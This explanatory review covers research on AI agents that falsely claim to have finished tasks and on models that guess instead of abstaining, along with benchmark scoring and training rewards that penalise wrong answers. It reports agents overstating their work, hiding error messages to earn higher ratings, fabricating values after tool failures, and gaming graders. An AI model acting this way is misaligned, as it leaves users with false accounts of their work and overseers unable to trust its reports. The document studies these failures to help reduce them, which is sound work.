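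Advani found a higher rate of false success reports in AppWorld, where agents use simulated email, payment and music apps and record "success" or "fail" when they finish. The agents, which used older models such as GPT-4o, recorded "success" in 76% of the runs they failed. The figure excludes runs that ended without a recorded status and two agent designs that always recorded "success".

AI companies have begun to publish their own measurements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, states that the model falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier Claude models did in an automated audit. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for software developers that cites Anthropic's system card, 4.6% of the summaries that the previous version, Fable 5, wrote of its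 coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews in the main test by Smyth and colleagues, so a model's honesty can evidently vary with the kind of report.

Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the kinds of misbehaviour the company found in coding tasks from its own staff. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the most frequent kind occurred in about 0.25% of these tasks. In the file reviews, the three GPT-5.6 models misled in 94% of incomplete runs. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI's is a percentage of all tasks, including those the agent completed, and perhaps also because everyday tasks are less tedious than 240 proofs.

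### Why a false report might earn more

Smyth and colleagues explain their results with an argument similar to the payoff calculation. On an easy task, an agent does the work and reports it, so rewarding the report also rewards the work. As tasks become harder or more tedious, finishing them takes more work, while claiming to have finished still takes little. An agent with 519 documents to review can skip most of the reading and lose reward only if the grader notices.

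They describe two ways training could produce false claims of success. Graders may have accepted convincing reports of unfinished work, so that training reinforced those reports directly. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the agents always did what they reported. Training would then never have taught them to distinguish finishing a task from claiming to have finished it, and the difference would have appeared only when users gave them longer jobs. Better graders would help if the first explanation is right. If the second is right, even a perfect grader would have found no false reports to correct, and trainers would need to add tasks that agents are likely to leave unfinished.

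Smyth and colleagues say that testing whether such pressure causes overclaiming is beyond the scope of their work. They also note that giving a whole run a single score doesn't by itself favour false claims. The sentence "I read all 240 files" can increase the reward only if the grader reads it and can't check it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that when human raters see only part of what an agent does, training on their judgments can favour behaviour that looks better to them than it is. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the rater sees only the log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, so a failed installation may leave an empty log. Suppose, to simplify, that the rater deducts 1 point for a visible error and thinks that an empty log hides an error 30% of the time. The rater then deducts only 0.3 points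 for an empty log, so the agent scores higher by hiding an error, even though the rater knows that agents sometimes do this.

Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. Advani asked five of them to tell false claims of success from real successes in the tau2-bench runs, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. A score of 0.5 is chance. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even when given the full task specification. The best result came from a judge that did not see the agent's closing message. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data.

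The judges did even worse when Advani compared false claims with honest failure reports. Both kinds of run had failed, but the judges usually rated the honest ones as the clearer failures. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest closing messages in a confident style and changed nothing else in the run, and this changed roughly 20 to 25% of verdicts. A grader like this, if used in training, would be more likely to accept a false claim than an honest report on the same failed work. But Advani tested the judges as monitors, and the graders that companies use in training may be better.

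Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after this change and still misled users in most of the reviews they didn't finish. Perhaps the training on impossible tasks didn't carry over to tasks that were possible but tedious, or perhaps the reward was never the main cause.

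Anthropic also measured how often Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in its written reasoning during training when the prompt did not mention one. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model did so in most of the longer coding runs. This shows that it takes graders into account, as an agent that optimizes for acceptance would. But the rate hardly rose during training, and Anthropic doesn't think the model was trying to game the grader in most of these cases.

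The effect of difficulty is unclear too. If false claims spread because finishing takes more effort, they should be more common on harder tasks. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that cheating was concentrated on its hardest tasks. In AppWorld the trend went the other way: agents falsely claimed success in 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success also made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. They may have stopped before they saw any sign that something was wrong.

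### When a tool fails without saying so

The main factor in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) is a lack of clear signs of failure. The researchers asked a model for facts it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The model had to call the tool, which always returned something unusable. In two of the eight kinds of failure, the result carried an error status. In the other six, the status was "ok", but the value was, for example, missing, out of date, blacked out or scrambled into characters such as "#Zx!!".

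The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool result didn't support, or if it declined to answer and invented a reason, such as a policy against disclosing balances. They also counted responses that repeated the garbled text "#Zx!!" as the balance without a warning, so some of the "dishonest" responses may come from careless reading. The main tests used one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 688 questions.

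The model gave dishonest responses 14.1% of the time when the prompt told it to base its answer on the tool's result, 10.2% with a neutral prompt, and 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. The CrewAI figure comes from a simpler test procedure. The kind of failure mattered much more than the prompt. Under the first prompt, the model gave no dishonest answers when the tool returned an error status, but 45% of answers were dishonest when the tool returned "ok" with a blacked-out value.

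Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction to the prompts. It required the model to write a line saying whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered, and listed what counts as a failure. (They call this one sentence, though it runs to three.)

| Prompt | Dishonest responses | With the added status line |
|---|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues' own prompt | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| CrewAI (half of the subject areas) | 28.3% | 6.1% |
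| LlamaIndex | 13.4% | 3.6% |
| smolagents | 12.1% | 5.8% |

With the researchers' own prompt, the number of dishonest responses fell from 97 to 6. The improvement was smaller in the three frameworks, a two- to fivefold reduction. Telling the model to verify the tool's result, without offering "FAILED" as an answer, reduced the rate only to between 4.5% and 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. They examined the prompts of nine frameworks, and none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails. The list of failures in the added text may also have helped, since the model no longer had to infer that a blacked-out value is useless.

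This competes with the reward explanation, because the model's training was the same with and without the status line. The reward explanation also fits these fabrications poorly. An invented balance would almost never match the real one, so a program checking the answer would reject it, and pass/fail training would rarely reinforce it. A simpler explanation is that tools usually work in training, so the model learns to pass on whatever value a tool returns, and does the same with a broken value unless something marks it as broken.

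Advani's data show a similar pattern. False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check and change the state of the system. When the customer replies that the phone still doesn't work, the agent gets a signal similar to an error status. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because there was only one such set of tasks, with 15 false claims.

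The evidence for the status line also has limits. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is well behind current models. Sethi and colleagues tested three others under fewer conditions and found effects in the same direction, with higher rates in the smaller models. The judge came from the same family as the main model, and one person checked only 30 of its labels. Every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so the study doesn't show how often the line would lead a model to report failure when the tool had worked.

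Missing signals also explain the dishonest reports in the file reviews less well. The prompts asked the agents how they had scoped their work, and the transcripts showed which files they had opened. But the agent that opened 106 of 519 files got no such count from a tool, and Smyth and colleagues did not test a prompt that required agents to state how many files they had read. If that requirement made most of the reports honest, the original prompt would explain more of the problem in the file reviews too.

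Training would still matter even with that result, because how a model behaves when its prompt doesn't mention failure depends on how its developers trained it. A status line may override a habit that pass/fail rewards created. Testing this would require training runs that use the same tasks and prompts and differ only in the reward, since comparing prompts on a finished model can't show where the habit came from.

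## Exams and AI benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

To discourage guessing, some exams deduct marks for wrong answers, and others give partial credit for a blank. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues list as examples India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE tests in the United States. They propose similar scoring for AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Their proposal is meant to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that a model makes with confidence, but the argument also applies to an agent's claim that it has finished a task.

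### What a deduction does to a guess

On a question with five options, a blind guess is right one time in five. If a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, the guess scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 on average, the same as a blank. A deduction of this size removes the reward only for random answers, because a student who can rule out one option has a 25% chance of being right and still gains about 0.06 points on average by guessing.

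Kalai and colleagues note that these exams state the rule in their instructions, and that test-takers often know how confident they need to be before a guess is worth making. They use exams as an analogy and give no data on how students respond to the deductions. The arithmetic applies to a student who cares only about the average score, and a student who dislikes risk would leave more blanks. It fits reinforcement learning better, because training optimizes the average reward.

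### Why abstaining is never best under pass/fail grading

The preprint's Observation 1 states that under binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The question has a finite list of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions. The grader gives every abstention 0 and every other response 1 or 0, with at least one receiving 1. The test-taker knows all this but doesn't know which responses receive 1.

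The grader is certain to accept at least one non-abstaining response, so the acceptance probabilities of these responses add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be above 0. The average score of that response equals its probability of being accepted, while abstaining scores 0. For example, if a model has no idea when someone's birthday is, any date it names has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know".

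Under Observation 1, at least one guess beats abstaining, but others may not. The result holds only if an acceptable response exists. If a coding task's tests contradict each other, no patch can pass, so guessing and admitting failure both score 0. The result also doesn't account for the resources an attempt uses.

### Ten benchmarks and their treatment of "I don't know"

To see how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), rank models on a benchmark of their own. The four leaderboards use ten different benchmarks in total.

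| Benchmark | What earns the score | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | The right option on a multiple-choice question | None |
| BBH | The right option or an exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | A final answer equivalent to the reference answer | None |
| HLE | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions about the form of a text | None |
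| SWE-bench | A software patch that passes unit tests | None |
| WildBench | A language model's rating from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors. Kalai and colleagues infer that "I don't know" could score below a hallucination, though they did not test this on actual ratings.

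SWE-bench is the closest of the ten to the coding agent's task in the earlier examples. Its 2,294 problems come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent scores 0 on a problem whether it submits a broken patch or reports that it found no fix.

HLE also publishes each model's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. This doesn't discourage guessing either, because a model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error.

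The survey covers only prominent leaderboards. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of evaluations, and some include questions to which "I don't know" is the correct answer. But Ravikumar found that four other widely used benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) give no credit for abstaining. The first two are multiple-choice tests with four options, so a model that picks at random scores 25%.

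### Leaderboards that now penalize errors

Some newer benchmarks penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and an abstention earns 0. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reprints the benchmark's prompt, which asks the model to be clear when it doesn't know but does not give the size of the penalty.

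Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 at its high setting answered more questions correctly (39%, against 36% for Claude), but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, also publishes a widely quoted Intelligence Index that combines several tests. In version 4.3, from September 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and the "non-hallucination" rate for 5%. Raschka gives the same weights for version 5.0. If the non-hallucination rate is how often the model avoids a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one, these weights discourage weak guesses. For a model that gets 40% of the questions right and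 gives wrong answers to 40% of the rest, one more guess raises the index on average only if it has at least a 56% chance of being right. But these two measures make up only 15% of the index, and the Artificial Analysis methodology for version 5.0.1 also includes a version of HLE, which in its original form gave no credit for abstaining.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, according to the *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues (April 2026). Ravikumar notes that the FACTS leaderboard lists each model's hedging rate beside its accuracy.

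### Stating the penalty in the question

A penalized benchmark needs a number for the penalty, and the ranking can depend heavily on that number. Ravikumar rescored published results from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with penalties of 1 and 2. The models are old, but they show the effect clearly:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
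| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Among the eight models Ravikumar rescored, o1-preview ranks first when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and fifth when it is 2. Claude 3 Sonnet, which attempted only a quarter of the questions, moves from fourth to first. He therefore recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties.

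Kalai and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they call an "open rubric". The question includes the scoring rule, for example that "correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers receive −1", so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. The preprint calls these stated thresholds confidence targets. It pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure used in the *Nature* article. If there is no penalty, the model is instructed to make its best guess.

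"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that without a stated penalty for wrong answers, a model has to judge how bad an error would be, and reasonable people disagree about this. For example, making up the expansion of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but give no numbers. If the question states the penalty, one model can be the best at every penalty level, by guessing when there is no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

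However, users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model could therefore follow the rule perfectly on a benchmark and still guess when someone asks it an ordinary question.

### The SimpleQA experiment

The *Nature* article tests whether open rubrics would make a technique for reducing hallucinations look worth adopting. In February 2026, the researchers put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. Using the technique, a model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It returned the first answer if they did and "I don't know" if they didn't.

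They ran the test first with the plain questions and then with the rule stated, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. The rubric expressed each penalty as the equivalent credit for abstaining. Each cell below gives the average score per question without the mitigation and then with it.

| Model | Plain question, penalty 0 | Plain question, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
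|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the mitigation lowers for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rate. For GPT-5, errors fell from 0.49 − 0.05 = 44% of questions to 0.42 − 0.28 = 14%. The mitigation therefore reduced errors by 30 percentage points and right answers by 7, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would see only the 7-point drop.

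When the rule was stated, the mitigation raised every model's score at every penalty. Most of this result did not depend on stating the rule. On the plain questions, a penalty of 1 is enough for the mitigation to raise all four models' scores. Calculated from the rounded figures, the mitigation breaks even at a penalty of about 0.23 for GPT-5 and about 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro, the highest of the four.

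The open rubric changes the result only at penalty 0, where the mitigation worked differently. Because the model had instructions never to abstain, the second step picked the better of the two answers. The small gains in that column therefore come from having two attempts to choose from, not from abstaining. They still show that a developer could adopt the whole package without losing accuracy, provided the model can identify the kind of question.

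Stating the rule also helped without the mitigation. At penalty 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalty 0, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46, presumably because it had been declining questions it could sometimes guess correctly. The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception.

The four models did not abstain enough, however. Without the mitigation, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at penalty 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above that level. Training on penalties may not fix this, because some models keep answering as if there were no penalty.

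In a separate comparison of two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the plain questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while the newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly. o4-mini therefore scored higher on accuracy, despite making nearly four times as many errors. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. This indicates that GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy on the plain questions came from abstaining, not from having less knowledge.

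### From benchmark scores to training rewards

Benchmark scores influence which models developers build and release, but they are not the reward used in training. OpenAI concedes in its summary of the preprint by Kalai and colleagues that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The *Nature* article argues that the effect is indirect, because developers use scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, and so may reject a method that prevents errors but lowers accuracy.

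This is plausible, but the SimpleQA experiment only shows which choice a given score would favour. The researchers trained no models, and they don't document any developer rejecting such a method because of its accuracy score. GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, but that didn't stop OpenAI from releasing it.

According to a summary of a talk by Santosh Vempala, Kalai's co-author, the later stages of training also penalise "I don't know" as much as an error. The survey of ten benchmarks can't establish this, because it covered public tests and not the rewards that companies use in training.

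According to Ravikumar, changing a benchmark affects which models get selected, but it affects training directly only where developers also train on the benchmark, as they do with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. He cites Yin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on GSM8K made models more likely to call tools that weren't available, although the training involved no tools. He also cites Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training for reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, though they compared only two pairs of models.

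For coding agents, the benchmark and the training reward often have the same pass/fail form, but they are separate programs. If SWE-bench began to deduct points for broken patches, an agent in training would still earn nothing for admitting failure until its developer changed the reward too. Developers can also change the reward without waiting for benchmarks. Ravikumar accepts that several companies have already made their models better at abstaining by training them for honesty. He argues that benchmark reform is necessary but not sufficient to close the remaining gap, though he presents part of that argument as a conjecture.

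### What "I don't know" would mean for unfinished work

Kalai and colleagues want to add confidence targets to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench. On a factual question, a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention are easy to tell apart. But an agent's patch may be partly right, and the accompanying message may be accurate even if the patch fails.

Suppose an agent makes seventeen of twenty tests pass and reports that the other three still fail. If the benchmark counts this as a wrong answer with a penalty of 3, the agent scores −3. It would score 0 if it submitted nothing, although the user would probably prefer the partial fix and the accurate warning. If the benchmark instead counts the report as an abstention, the agent scores 0, the same as an agent that did no work.

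Under a single threshold, whether an agent should claim success on a long task also depends on how the benchmark divides up the work. If a job needs ten independent changes and the agent is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. With a threshold of 75%, the agent should claim success if each change is scored separately, but not if the job is scored as a whole.

Scoring the parts separately would help in some cases. In the review of 240 proofs described earlier, a benchmark could give 1 point for each file the agent correctly says it has read, deduct 1 for each false claim, and give 0 for each file it lists as unread. An agent that read 74 files and said so would score 74. One that opened a single file and claimed to have read all 240 would score 1 − 239 = −238. This works because the transcript shows which files the agent opened. A software repair has no natural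 list of parts, so an agent could raise its score by adding easy claims to its report.

Unlike a student who leaves an exam question blank, an agent that stops partway through a task can also do damage. If it gives up halfway through moving a database, it may leave the database in a worse state than before, so the score would have to depend on the state of the system as well as on whether the agent admits it didn't finish.

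Ravikumar regards multi-step tasks as an open problem for this kind of scoring, because an agent commits itself gradually over many steps rather than in one answer. He thinks it is already practical to score tasks that are known to be impossible, such as a request for the current time when the agent has no tool to look it up. For these tasks, the benchmark's designer knows in advance that declining is correct and can give it full credit without judging how much of the work the agent completed.

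## Training models with a penalty for wrong answers

A developer who wants a model to guess less could tell it the penalty for a wrong answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tried this on eleven models, and most hardly changed their behaviour. They then added the penalty to the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, and the small models they trained learned to abstain.

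### Eleven models told about a penalty

The eleven models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and versions of Llama, Qwen and Kimi. They answered 1,319 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, 1,273 medical exam questions from MedQA and 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Every prompt offered "I don't know" as an answer. Except in a control version, the prompts also included a scoring rule and an instruction to maximize expected reward. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points.

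On MedQA no model abstained at any penalty, in about 70,000 answers. On GSM8K abstention stayed near zero. Answering everything may have been reasonable at low penalties. A model that gets 96% of GSM8K right, and can't identify its wrong answers, earns a positive average score by answering everything as long as the penalty is below 24. But at a penalty of 100 it should answer only when the answer has at least a 99% chance of being right, and answering everything would earn it an average of 0.96 − 4 = −3.04 per question.

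The result was different on GPQA, where the models were right only 24 to 74% of the time. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of the questions without a penalty and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. These rates are still low for a rule that requires 99% confidence. In one GSM8K run with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote in its reasoning that the question was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong number anyway.

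### Why another experiment found more abstention

In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, described in the previous section, models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose. This conflicts less with the MedQA result than it seems to, because the models in the SimpleQA experiment still answered far too often at penalties of 3 and 9. But their abstention rate did rise, while on MedQA it stayed at zero, and at least three things could explain the difference.

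One possible explanation is the difficulty of the questions. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and GPT-5 got 44% of them wrong, so a model has more reason to doubt its answers there than on GSM8K. GPT-4o's results support this explanation, since it was given the same wording on MedQA and GPQA but abstained only on GPQA. Difficulty isn't enough by itself, though. Mohamadi and colleagues also prompted a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on medical questions that it got wrong about half the time, and it abstained on 6.6% of them at a stated penalty of 1 and 5.9% at a penalty of 5.

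The models also differ, since most of those that Kalai and colleagues used are newer than the eleven models. Some developers have probably trained recent models to abstain, as the gap between GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini suggests.

The wording also differed. Kalai and colleagues stated the credit for abstaining, which equals the confidence threshold, so a credit of 75% means a threshold of 75%. Mohamadi and colleagues stated the deduction for a wrong answer, so the model had to work out that a penalty of 25 means a threshold of 96%. The baselines differed too. At a penalty of 0, Kalai and colleagues told the models to make their best guess, so part of the later increase came from removing that instruction. The control prompt on GSM8K, MedQA and GPQA, by contrast, already allowed "I don't know".

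The questions and the age of the models seem to be the most likely causes, but neither group tested the same models on both sets of questions, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### Putting the penalty into the reward

Reinforced Hesitation uses the penalty-only reward from the worked calculation, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-L$ for a wrong answer. An answer in the wrong format loses a further $L/2$. Mohamadi and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so a larger penalty produces a larger correction.

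The first experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, with 80,000 logic puzzles for training and another 10,000 for testing. The puzzles are about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model got about 84% right and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, which leaves 3% wrong. The paper reports an error rate below 2%, but its other figures imply 3 to 4%. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on about a third of the puzzles and got more than 99% of those it answered right. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

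They repeated the test with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They also repeated it with Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. Each row below shows models trained with the same penalty.

| Penalty | Threshold | MATH: right | MATH: wrong | MATH: abstained | MedMCQA: right | MedMCQA: wrong | MedMCQA: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
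| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | not reported | not reported | 99.6% |

The medical models also abstained on MedQA, which wasn't in their training data. The model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on 24% of the questions in the test where the eleven prompted models had never abstained.

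The MATH figures probably overstate the models' performance a little, because Mohamadi and colleagues chose the best version of each model using the same 2,538 problems on which they report results. The grader also marked some correct answers wrong only because their notation differed from the reference, for example in how a fraction was typeset. These made up 10 to 21% of the answers it marked wrong, depending on the model. In training, such errors would penalize a model for correct answers.

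*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reward with the penalty fixed at 1. It reports that, on questions that require factual knowledge, hallucinations fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and a "truthfulness" score rose from 5.3% to 37.2%. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, as its default weights suggest, right answers rose from about 49% to 57%. A penalty therefore doesn't have to reduce the share of right answers when the same training also makes the model better at the task.

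### Combining models trained at different penalties

Models trained at different penalties can also work in sequence, as a cascade. The model trained at a penalty of 10 sees each question first. If it abstains, the question goes to the models trained at 5, 2, 1 and 0 in turn, and the first answer given is final. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues compared cascades of different lengths with majority voting, in which the no-penalty model answers each question 16 times and the most common answer is used.

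| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 10 only | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 1 |
| 10, then 5 | 82.6% | 5.4% | 12.0% | 1.34 |
| 10, 5, 2, then 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, then 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.58 |
| Majority vote, no penalty | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 16 |

According to the paper's abstract, cascading outperforms majority voting, but on MATH voting was slightly more accurate. The cascade's advantage is that it needs about a tenth as many queries. But if it ends with the no-penalty model, which answers whatever the others declined, it loses most of the reduction in errors. Stopping one model earlier keeps errors at 6.9%, but the model trained at a penalty of 1 does about as well alone, with 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong.

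A simpler version asks one model again whenever it abstains. On the logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised the penalty-1 model's correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. Wrong answers also rose, from 3% to 7%, because a model asked the same question repeatedly will sometimes guess.

### Varying the payment for "I don't know"

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the penalty at 1 and varied the payment for abstaining, $h$, which could be negative. The threshold is then $(1+h)/2$, so payments of −0.5 and 0.3 correspond to thresholds of 25% and 65%. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, on about 8,000 examples. These are their results on MedMCQA:

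| Payment $h$ | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8% / 48.6% / 6.6% | 65.4% / 27.3% / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10.3% / 41% |

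Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. The first row of the table makes this less convincing. Before training, Qwen with the option to abstain made as many errors as it did after training with a reward of 0, and its share of right answers was 10 points higher. Training with a reward of 0.3 lowered both the error rate and the share of right answers by 17 points. The test set also had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

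On MATH, reinforcement learning alone never taught Granite to abstain. Before training, the model gave "I don't know" as its answer only 0.03% of the time, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore tried teaching abstention first, by supervised training on example answers. One version replaced a random 30% of the example answers with "I don't know". The other, based on a method called R-Tuning, used "I don't know" to replace the answers to questions the model had got wrong.

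The random version did abstain on MATH, on 39% of the questions. Compared with the untrained model, errors fell from 54% to 26% and right answers from 46% to 35%. But reinforcement learning alone had raised right answers to 66% and cut errors to 34%, so adding the supervised step lowered errors by 8 points and right answers by 31. R-Tuning did worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong. The researchers attribute this to its training examples, about 60% of which were "I don't know" answers, and the model didn't recover from them.

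On MedMCQA, the two versions ranked in the opposite order for Granite. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, R-Tuning left it at 47% right and 45% wrong, about the same as reinforcement learning alone, while the random version gave 39% right and 40% wrong. R-Tuning also kept Granite stable when the reward was 0, where it abstained on 7% of the questions instead of 78%. For Qwen, the random version with a reward of 0.1 lost 14 points of right answers compared with the untrained model and made no fewer errors.

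### One model for every penalty

Training a separate model for every penalty takes a lot of compute, and a user may want to choose the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on MATH with a penalty drawn at random for each question and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 for the separate models. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better. An earlier method by Wu and colleagues, Explicit Risk Thresholding, had failed more completely, with the same error rate whatever the prompt stated.

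He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace that failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. As in the earlier example with two attempts, the division cancels the size of the penalty. If a group has only two different rewards and a share $\rho$ of its attempts gets the higher one, the advantages are

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}} \quad\text{and}\quad -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}},$$

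and the penalty doesn't appear in either. Its size survives only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, which were rare in training. Sampling 16 attempts instead of 8 didn't solve the problem.

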